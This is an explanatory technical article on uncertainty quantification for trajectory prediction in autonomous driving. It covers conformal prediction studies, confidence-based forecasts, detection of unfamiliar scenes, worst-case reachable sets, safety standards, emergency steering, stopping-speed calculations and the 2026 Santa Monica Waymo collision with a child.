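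In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated predictions separately for four driving situations in the nuPlan data. The predictions covered vehicles, not pedestrians, and extended 8 seconds ahead. They based the regions on errors measured along and across the road, and replaced the equal division of risk with a statistical model of how errors at different moments are related.

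| Situation | Coverage, 90% target | Average area | Coverage, 95% target | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Roundabout (pick-up and drop-off areas) | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

At the 90% target, the regions at intersections are seven times as large as those in normal driving. A single size for both would therefore be too small at intersections or far too large in normal driving, although Shu and colleagues did not test a pooled calibration. Coverage during lane changes was slightly below both targets. Coverage is also measured leniently, since a case counts as covered if any one of several predicted paths stays within its limits. That path can't be identified in advance, so a planner would have to avoid the regions around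 all of them.

Regions of 1,313 m² are too large to be useful for planning, so Shu and colleagues also estimated how much of each forecast a planner can use. They cut off the forecast when a risk score based on uncertainty along and across the road passes a limit. With an 80% coverage target, this left 3.9 seconds in normal driving, 2.5 seconds in the roundabout group, 1.1 seconds at intersections and 0.8 seconds during lane changes. With a 95% target, no situation had more than half a second left. A car at 50 km/h needs about 2.4 seconds to stop, which is longer than the usable forecast at an intersection under either target.

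### When people react to the car

Exchangeability fails if pedestrians react to the car, because errors measured under one way of driving may not apply once new regions change how the car drives. Lindemann and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the car's actions don't affect pedestrians, which they consider approximately true when the car drives cautiously.

Binny and Dixit calibrate the regions' radii repeatedly. The vehicle first drives with no regions while the system records how far others depart from its predictions. The system calculates radii from those errors, drives with them, records new errors and calculates again, until the radii stop changing. To prevent large swings, it uses a weighted average of the previous radii and those calculated from the new errors.

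Binny and Dixit prove that the process settles if each round's change is smaller than the last. Whether this happens depends on the product of two sensitivities: how much the radii change when behaviour changes, and how much behaviour changes when the radii do. If the product is 0.5, a change of 0.4 m leads to one of at most 0.2 m, then at most 0.1 m. The proof assumes that the planner responds smoothly, but a tiny change in a radius may make a car switch abruptly between passing before a pedestrian and passing after.

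Tests of the method used simulated vehicles crossing a circle 10 m wide. Only one vehicle used prediction regions in the two-vehicle tests, while all three did in the three-vehicle tests. A run was successful if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Misses, two vehicles (target 15%) | Collisions | Successful runs | Misses, three vehicles (target 10%) | Collisions | Successful runs |
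|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the calibration made the regions so large that they almost never missed, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the same calibration made the regions too small, and they missed four times as often as intended. Engineers therefore can't correct for reactions by adding a fixed margin, because they don't know in advance whether the regions will be too large or too small.

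Repeated calibration brought the miss rate much closer to the target, using the same total of 1,000 calibration runs. With two vehicles, collisions rose from none to one in 200 runs, or to three with retraining. The success rate rose because there were fewer deadlocks. With three vehicles, the miss rate without retraining slightly exceeded the 10% target, and the radii began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

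The other vehicles in these tests were automated and planned their paths much as the first one did, whereas pedestrians vary and may change their habits as they get used to self-driving cars. The first round would also be unacceptable on a street because the vehicle drives with no regions, and 43% of such runs in the simulation ended in a collision. A real car would have to start by driving very cautiously.

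Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim to keep the guarantee valid as the car's policy changes. After each change, they adjust the regions according to how sensitive other people's paths are to it. The car follows a fixed plan during each run, and updates happen between runs. The method avoids relying on regions that have not yet settled, but it requires a sound estimate of how strongly people react.

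Pedestrians' reactions can also make a prediction error harmless. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) points out that a pedestrian who gives way to a robot may depart from the forecast and leave the robot more room. If error is measured only as distance, this counts the same as a step into the robot's path, so wider margins can block space that has just opened up. The paper's method estimates which pedestrians are likely to respond and adjusts the robot's driving accordingly.

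### Updating the region on the road

Calibration data also become outdated, since a new school may open beside the route, winter may change how people walk, or a software update may alter the tracks that the predictor receives. One defence is robust conformal prediction, which makes the regions large enough for every error distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this method for planning, but someone still has to choose the distance.

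Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, instead adjusts the regions as errors come in. It replaces the fixed δ in the rank rule with a working value α(t), and updates that value after each scored prediction:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(δ − miss(t)).

δ is still the target miss rate, miss(t) is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The table shows a few steps with δ = 0.05, γ = 0.01 and 99 stored errors.

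| Outcome of the last prediction | α | Rank of the error used as the radius |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.0500 | 95th |
| Inside | 0.0505 | 95th |
| Outside | 0.0410 | 96th |
| Outside | 0.0315 | 97th |
| Inside | 0.0320 | 97th |

Each miss lowers α by 0.0095 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so 19 hits cancel one miss, and α can hold steady only if one prediction in twenty misses. α can't keep falling, because a low enough α makes the region infinite, so it can't miss. In this example, at most 55 of 1,000 predictions can miss, provided the system scores each prediction before it issues the next. This limit holds however people behave and doesn't require exchangeability.

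Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) use this update for a robot moving among recorded pedestrians in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*. Their planner blocks any action that could take the robot into a region. In their worked example, they store the last 30 errors and set γ = 0.0008. After an error of 0.068 with a radius of 0.736, α rises from 0.0495 to 0.04954, and the radius stays at the largest of the 30 errors. Because γ is so small, most of the adaptation comes from the stored errors. An error larger than the current radius becomes the largest in the list, so the next radius is at least that large.

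But the region grows only after a miss, so it doesn't protect against the first unexpected movement. The system also can't measure the error in a two-second forecast until two seconds have passed, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m.

A system can also meet a long-run average target even if its misses happen at the most dangerous moments. A child who runs into the road might cause five misses in two seconds, far fewer than the 50 that a 5% target allows in 1,000 predictions. A system could even meet the target with regions that are infinite 95% of the time and empty the rest.

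### CoCoNav

In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to keep the regions finite while still adapting them to new errors. Their method directly adjusts a separate radius for each look-ahead time, using proportional-integral control, as cruise control does. The proportional part adds a little to the radius after each miss and subtracts much less after each hit. The integral part responds to the accumulated excess of misses over the target, and grows without limit if the excess gets too large.

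The planner first penalises paths that enter the regions but does not forbid them, so it can always find a path. A separate check then accepts the path only if it stays clear of every region. If the path fails, the robot tries a set of prepared manoeuvres, such as slowing or turning, and brakes if none passes. This reduces the freezing that large regions cause when a planner treats them as off-limits.

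Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone. The limit is the sum of the target miss rate, the share of steps in which tracking missed a person, the share of steps in which no manoeuvre passed the check, and an allowance that shrinks over time. They give no figures for the two shares, and the allowance falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the constant that sets its size were 1, the allowance would still be 11 percentage points after a million steps.

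In simulation, a small robot crossed a 10 m square among 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians who moved in one of three patterns. Across ten runs in each of the nine settings, CoCoNav reached the goal 83 times and collided twice. With eight people walking towards the robot, CoCoNav took 39 seconds on average, while a planner with adaptive conformal prediction took 102 seconds and never finished within the time limit.

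The results are evidence that CoCoNav's calibration keeps the robot moving, but not that it makes the robot safer. In a comparison where only the calibration method differed, the robot collided in 20% of runs with CoCoNav's method and 10% with the adaptive one, probably two collisions versus one. By the paper's measure, CoCoNav succeeded in every run, compared with 20% for the adaptive method, and it took half as long. Adding the check to the planner raised the average closest distance from 0.52 m to 0.56 m, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

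CoCoNav also combines the errors for all pedestrians by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root, and then uses the result to set the radius of each person's region. If 12 people are each 0.2 m from their predicted positions, every region needs a radius of 0.69 m. With the largest error instead, as Lindemann and colleagues suggest, the radius would be only 0.2 m.

### Can resizing make up for a poor predictor?

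Critics often object that conformal prediction, like enlarging a covariance, can't move a region that is in the wrong place. Suppose a predictor always predicts that pedestrians will walk on, but 3% cross the road and end up about 4 m from the predicted position. If the errors for the others have a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the 95% radius is 1.1 m and misses almost everyone who crosses, while the 99% radius is about 4.2 m for every pedestrian.

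With conformal prediction, a predictor's faults make its regions larger, so engineers can see them before the car drives. Yang and colleagues expect less accurate predictors to have larger radii and to leave the planner with fewer possible paths. Comparing predictors by region size at equal coverage is fairer than comparing their predicted spreads, because a predictor can't look better by underestimating its uncertainty.

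This works only if the engineers choose a coverage level high enough to include the behaviour that matters. In the example, the radius for 95% coverage is 1.1 m, and nothing about it indicates that anyone crosses. The 99% radius reveals the problem, but fixing it requires a better predictor. If the predictor also predicts a path across the road, and the error is measured to the nearest predicted path, two circles with a radius of 1.2 m are enough for 99% coverage. The car can then pass between them or wait, depending on where they are.

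A worst-case reachable set would also include the people who cross, and it needs no calibration data. But it doesn't distinguish likely paths from unlikely ones, and the two small circles depend on that distinction.

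## Recognising a failed prediction on the road and falling back

Adjusting a predicted region after each miss doesn't help with a pedestrian's first unexpected step. A car therefore has to detect a failing forecast quickly, and drive so that it can still stop, or at least hit the pedestrian at a lower speed, if it detects the failure late.

### Model confidence

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe a robot that compares each step a person takes with its forecast and widens the forecast when the two don't match. The robot scores every possible step by how well it fits the person's presumed aim, such as walking straight to a known destination. The probability of a step is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the step's score and β is the robot's confidence in its model. Suppose a step towards the destination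 scores one unit higher than a step to the side. With β = 10, the robot rates the step towards the destination as about 22,000 times as likely. With β = 0.05, it rates that step as only about 5% more likely, so the forecast spreads out in all directions.

The robot doesn't know the right β, so it holds a belief about several values and updates it by Bayes' rule after each step:

new belief in β ∝ (probability of the observed step under β) × (old belief in β).

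In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) adapted the method to Gaussian forecasts by dividing the predicted covariance by β. Suppose β is either 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged, or 0.1, which makes its standard deviation 3.2 times as large. A step that misses the forecast by z stated standard deviations along one axis multiplies the odds that β is 0.1 by √0.1 × e^(0.45z²). Before each new observation, the system moves its belief 5% of the way back to even odds. To get the spread, it averages the two values of β, weighted by belief. The table follows a pedestrian who keeps to the forecast for three steps, departs from it for two, and then matches it again.

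| Observation | Error in stated standard deviations | Belief in the low β | Stated spread multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 26% | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5% | 1.02 |
| 4 | 3 | 60% | 1.47 |
| 5 | 3 | 96% | 2.74 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 85% | 2.05 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 63% | 1.53 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 37% | 1.23 |

The partial return to even odds keeps the system from becoming overconfident. Without it, 50 accurate steps would make the low β so improbable that it would take 18 large errors in a row to bring it back to even odds.

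The forecast is narrowest just before the pedestrian does something unexpected, because every accurate step has raised the system's confidence. It then widens substantially only after two more observations. If observations are 0.4 seconds apart, this takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 m. Widening can take longer if the person turns gradually, because an error below 1.6 standard deviations raises the system's confidence in the original forecast.

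Widening the forecast may also not be enough. The man in an earlier example who turned to cross was ten standard deviations from his predicted position. Multiplying the spread by 2.74 still leaves him 3.6 standard deviations away, and a planner with a 1% risk limit ignores positions that far out. The car is then protected only if the predictor also moves the centre of the forecast.

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter that planned to fly at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction. When people walked straight to a known destination, updating β made little difference compared with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that updated β usually kept farther away from them than with either fixed value, and also arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown destination,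 it arrived several seconds sooner but came about as close to them.

Even the robot with a fixed low confidence came too close to people avoiding the spill. Probability dilution may have caused this, because the planner limited the probability of a person being in a small area around the robot. Fisac and colleagues do not test this explanation.

In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed the method further and flew a small quadcopter in the same space as a pedestrian.

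Computing speed is no longer the main source of delay. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produced a forecast for one person in 8 milliseconds by simulating thousands of possible paths in parallel on a graphics processor. Lu, Bui and colleagues note that a delay of 0.1 seconds lets a walking person and a robot moving at 1 m/s come 0.24 m closer together. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in that time. But faster computing can't detect a change of direction before the person has begun to make it.

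In tests with up to five people in a room, Lu and colleagues saw near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not moving as the model assumed. The robot was also too cautious at first because the forecasts filled most of the free space, so they gave almost no probability to fast movement by anyone standing still. That frees space in a room, but on a street the forecast would then all but exclude a child at the kerb suddenly running.

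### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Confidence in a forecast can fall because one person behaved unusually or because the predictor works badly in the whole scene, for example in snow. To find the second kind of failure, a detector looks for a lasting rise in prediction errors. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build on a running sum called CUSUM:

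S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ln[g(e)/f(e)]).

Here e is the latest prediction error, f is the probability density of errors in familiar scenes, and g is the density in unfamiliar ones. The sum rises after an error typical of unfamiliar scenes and falls after one typical of familiar scenes. The detector gives an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, b.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If an unfamiliar scene raises the sum by an average of 0.5 per observation, with one observation every 0.4 seconds, the alarm comes after about 3.2 seconds with b = 4 and about 8 seconds with b = 10. In the standard case of independent errors, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b observations, which is 22 seconds for b = 4 and almost two and a half hours for b = 10. As with adaptive conformal inference, the full error is known only once the forecast period has passed.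 Such a detector can be used to change how the car drives in snow, but it is too slow to protect someone who has just stepped off the kerb.

Prediction errors also vary in ordinary traffic. Guo and Su found that the errors switch between a low-error and a high-error state, with the high-error state accounting for 6% to 42% of them, depending on the predictor and the place. A detector with one fixed threshold might therefore misclassify a busy junction as an unfamiliar scene, so the 2025 version of their detector adjusts the threshold to the current state.

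*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents the next version of their method, which compares pairs of successive errors with the pairs seen in familiar scenes. Nobody has to specify in advance what errors in an unfamiliar scene look like. The table shows how often each method wrongly flags familiar driving when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases.

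| Method | Highway | Mixed urban | Unstructured urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss of each prediction on its own | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| CUSUM with adjusted threshold | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| Pairs of successive errors | 24% | 31% | 39% |

The new detector is clearly better, but its false-alarm rate of 39% is still a practical problem. If one case in 100 is unfamiliar, among 10,000 urban cases the detector catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags about 3,860 others, so only about one alarm in 42 is real. A car could reasonably respond to such an alarm by slowing down a little, but not by stopping in traffic.

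These results are for vehicle predictions, and pedestrians may be harder. In Guo and Su's analysis, the chance of switching between error states from one step to the next was 15% when cars followed each other on a highway and 91% in areas crowded with pedestrians.

### Worst-case reachable sets

A planner can avoid relying on probabilities by considering everywhere a pedestrian could physically get to. Suppose a person standing still can accelerate at up to a m/s² and run at up to V m/s. After t seconds, they can be anywhere within a circle of radius

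r = ½at² while they are still accelerating,

r = Vt − V²/(2a) once they have reached top speed.

With a = 2 m/s² and V = 3 m/s, they reach top speed after 1.5 seconds. The last column gives the greatest distance for someone already walking at 1.5 m/s who speeds up in the same direction.

| Time ahead | Radius from standing | Area | Farthest ahead if already walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.0 m | 3 m² | 2.4 m |
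| 2 s | 3.75 m | 44 m² | 5.4 m |
| 3 s | 6.75 m | 143 m² | 8.4 m |

After three seconds, the circle around a person at the kerb covers the nearest lane and most of the next. A car that had to stay out of such circles for its whole plan could hardly use a street with people on the pavement. This is another form of the freezing robot problem.

A car that rechecks continuously needs to predict only as far ahead as the time it takes to stop. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², it takes 2.4 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, 1.6 seconds from 30 km/h and 1.2 seconds from 20 km/h. A person starting from a standstill could cover 4.9 m, 2.5 m and 1.4 m in those times. The car would need sideways gaps of these sizes to guarantee stopping before the person reached its path.

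A fixed minimum distance, measured from where the person is now, is a simpler version of the same rule and needs no forecast either. A distance of 1.5 m would be enough at 20 km/h but a metre short at 30 km/h, so the minimum should increase with speed.

### Shrinking the set with traffic rules

Engineers can make reachable sets smaller by assuming that people obey traffic rules. Where pedestrians aren't supposed to cross, the planner cuts the set off at the kerb, and the car can pass at normal speed. But anyone who steps into the road there is outside the set from the first step. The system in the Tempe crash made a similar assumption, since it didn't consider crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

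The planner can drop the assumption as soon as a person breaks the rule, but it may then have little time left. Suppose someone steps off the kerb 1 m from the car's path at 1.5 m/s. They reach the path in 0.67 seconds, but the brakes take 0.4 seconds to act. In the remaining 0.27 seconds, the car slows by less than 7 km/h. Keeping the full set near schools and bus stops, and for children anywhere, would be safer, even though it slows the car down.

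Nakamura and Bansal's system estimates the set of places another road user could reach in the next three seconds, using model confidence instead of traffic rules to decide how large the set should be. When an observed movement is unlikely under the forecast, the system assumes the road user could steer and accelerate over a wider range and recalculates the set. Calculating each set from scratch would take too long, so they trained a neural network in advance to approximate them.

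In one simulated case, a human-driven car made a U-turn from the right-hand lane in front of an automated car travelling at 21 m/s (76 km/h). With the confidence update, the automated car detected the danger 52.5 m before the stop line and stopped smoothly. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10.5 m and crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

This is weak evidence about pedestrians. Nakamura and Bansal tested only two cases, both with cars, and tuned the lowest confidence value by hand on those same cases. The sets also included only the central 7.5% of the probability for each control, so they weren't worst-case sets. Even at the lowest confidence, that range extended only about half an original standard deviation on either side of the forecast.

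### What safety standards assume about pedestrians

Any safety rule based on what a pedestrian could do requires someone to choose limits on the pedestrian's assumed speed and acceleration. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, makes this choice explicit. It treats a car as responsible for a collision if the car left itself unable to avoid a person who moved within reasonable limits, such as an assumed top speed. The car does not have to prepare for a person who runs faster than that. RSS also requires caution where visibility is limited, so failing to detect a pedestrian there does not excuse a collision.

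IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumptions that safety models such as RSS must make about other road users, including how fast a pedestrian may move and accelerate. It leaves the values to developers and authorities. Lowering the assumed top speed from 3 to 2 m/s, for example, shrinks the three-second circle from 143 m² to 79 m², but a running child can then leave it. The standard lets others see and dispute the assumption, but a child may still move faster than assumed.

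Assigning blame correctly also does not prevent injuries. A child who ran faster than 2 m/s may be at fault under a rule, but the collision still injures the child. A developer who wants few injuries has to base limits on how people actually move, including people who break the rules.

ISO 21448, also from 2022, covers hazards in a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, for example because of limits in its sensors or predictions. It classifies situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones through testing and analysis, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also keep watching for new hazards after the system goes into service.

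Testing can find only some of the unknown hazards. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, testers need about 300,000 encounters. If 100 other behaviours each occur once in a million encounters, the testers will still have missed about 74 of them. A car that can stop in time doesn't need engineers to have identified each of these behaviours in advance.

### Braking and steering at the last moment

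A separate layer handles emergency manoeuvres when normal planning has already failed. In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026) built a test car that can either brake or swerve within its lane. In normal driving, a person controls the speed and the system steers. When the system predicts a collision with a pedestrian, it generates braking and steering manoeuvres and estimates the risk of each by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity. It then carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest total risk, and can replan a swerve every 0.2 seconds.

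The layer still needs a prediction to trigger it. If the car has fewer than three observations of a pedestrian, it assumes constant velocity. Otherwise, it uses one of two neural networks, depending on how reliable the tracking seems. The second is for poor tracking, and Tolksdorf and colleagues trained it on deliberately corrupted data. Noise raised the error in its predictions for 1.1 seconds ahead by 65%, compared with 461% for the ordinary network. In simulation, the system also chose the right manoeuvre more often when it weighed the risks directly than when it first checked whether one predicted path led to a collision, a check that can miss a real collision if the path is wrong.

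On a test track, the car drove at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed from behind an obstruction at 1.67 m/s. The car avoided the dummy by braking in 64.7% of the runs where the obstruction left enough room to brake, and by steering in 88.2% of those where there was time only to swerve. When the dummy was going to pass just in front of the car without a collision, the system intervened unnecessarily in half of the runs.

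Tolksdorf and colleagues also tested each manoeuvre on its own with the obstruction 1, 1.5 or 2 m from the edge of the lane. Braking worked more often than steering at 2 m, steering worked more often at 1.5 m, and only one steering run avoided the dummy at 1 m. A rough calculation explains this pattern. The car needs about 19 m to stop from 50 km/h. If it was 1.8 m wide and centred in its 3.5 m lane, it was about 24 m from the collision point when the dummy came into view with the obstruction at 2 m, about 19 m away at 1.5 m, and about 15 m away at 1 m.

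Even in runs that ended in a collision, braking always reduced the impact speed, and steering always turned a frontal collision into one with the side of the car. In the accident records that Tolksdorf and colleagues cite, pedestrians hit by the side of a car about a metre behind its front were roughly half as likely to be killed or severely injured as those hit by the front. But the false alarms would be a problem in a city, where people often pass close in front of cars, and hard braking can cause rear-end collisions.

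### How fast to drive past parked vehicles

The car also has to choose a speed that allows for someone it has not yet detected. If a person steps out D metres ahead, the car can stop in time when

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ D,

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. With t = 0.4 seconds and a = 7 m/s², it can stop within 10 m from up to 34 km/h and within 5 m from up to 22 km/h.

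But the person could step out when the car is at any distance, including very close. To be safe in every case, the car must come to a stop before the person reaches its path. If the sideways gap between the parked vehicle and the car's path is g, and the person moves at speed w, they arrive after g/w seconds. The car needs t + v/a seconds to stop, so the highest safe speed is

v = a × (g/w − t).

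| Sideways gap | Person walks at 1.5 m/s | Person runs at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 7 km/h | none |
| 1.5 m | 15 km/h | 3 km/h |
| 2 m | 24 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 3 m | 40 km/h | 15 km/h |

With a gap of 1 m, a running child reaches the car's path before the brakes take effect, so no speed is low enough for the car to stop in time. Traffic could not function if cars passed every parked vehicle at the speeds in the right-hand column, and human drivers don't drive that slowly. Designers must therefore accept some risk and decide where to reduce it, for example by making the car drive more slowly outside a school at the start of the day.

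Driving more slowly reduces the impact speed even when it can't prevent a collision. If the car brakes, its speed on hitting someone who has just reached its path is at most v − a × (g/w − t). With a 2 m gap and a running child, this limit is 23 km/h for a car initially travelling at 30 km/h and 13 km/h for one at 20 km/h. Moving half a metre farther from the parked vehicles raises the highest safe speed by about 8 km/h if the pedestrian is walking and 4 km/h if they are running.

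### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front, and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

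The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 12 m before that point. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed in the school zone or on impact.

With the delay and braking assumed above, a car needs 7.2 m and 1.5 seconds to stop from 17 mph. A child running at 3 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time, which is probably more than the gap between the queue and the car's path. At that speed, the car might therefore fail to stop in time for a child who ran out from the queue, however good its predictions were.

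Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its own model showed a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. If both braked equally hard, at 7 m/s², the human driver would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later. That is a plausible difference in reaction time, but the comparison does not cover whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

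If Waymo's approximate figures are right, a car travelling about 1 mph slower, with the same delay and braking, would have stopped before the point of contact. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. By Waymo's figures, that reduction was at least 17² − 6², or 253, which is enough to stop a car travelling at 15.9 mph. This is a calculation from those figures, not a finding by investigators.

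The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, is also examining approach speed. It opened an investigation on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to determine whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. NHTSA also plans to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to speed limits, and what it did after the impact. NHTSA describes the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which used video from the school and the car, describes a queue at a stop sign.

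In its account of 3 March 2026, the NTSB said that all aspects of the crash remained under investigation, and it has not yet published a probable cause. NHTSA's opening document contains questions but no findings. Neither document says that the car made a wrong prediction, or reports when its sensors first detected the girl.
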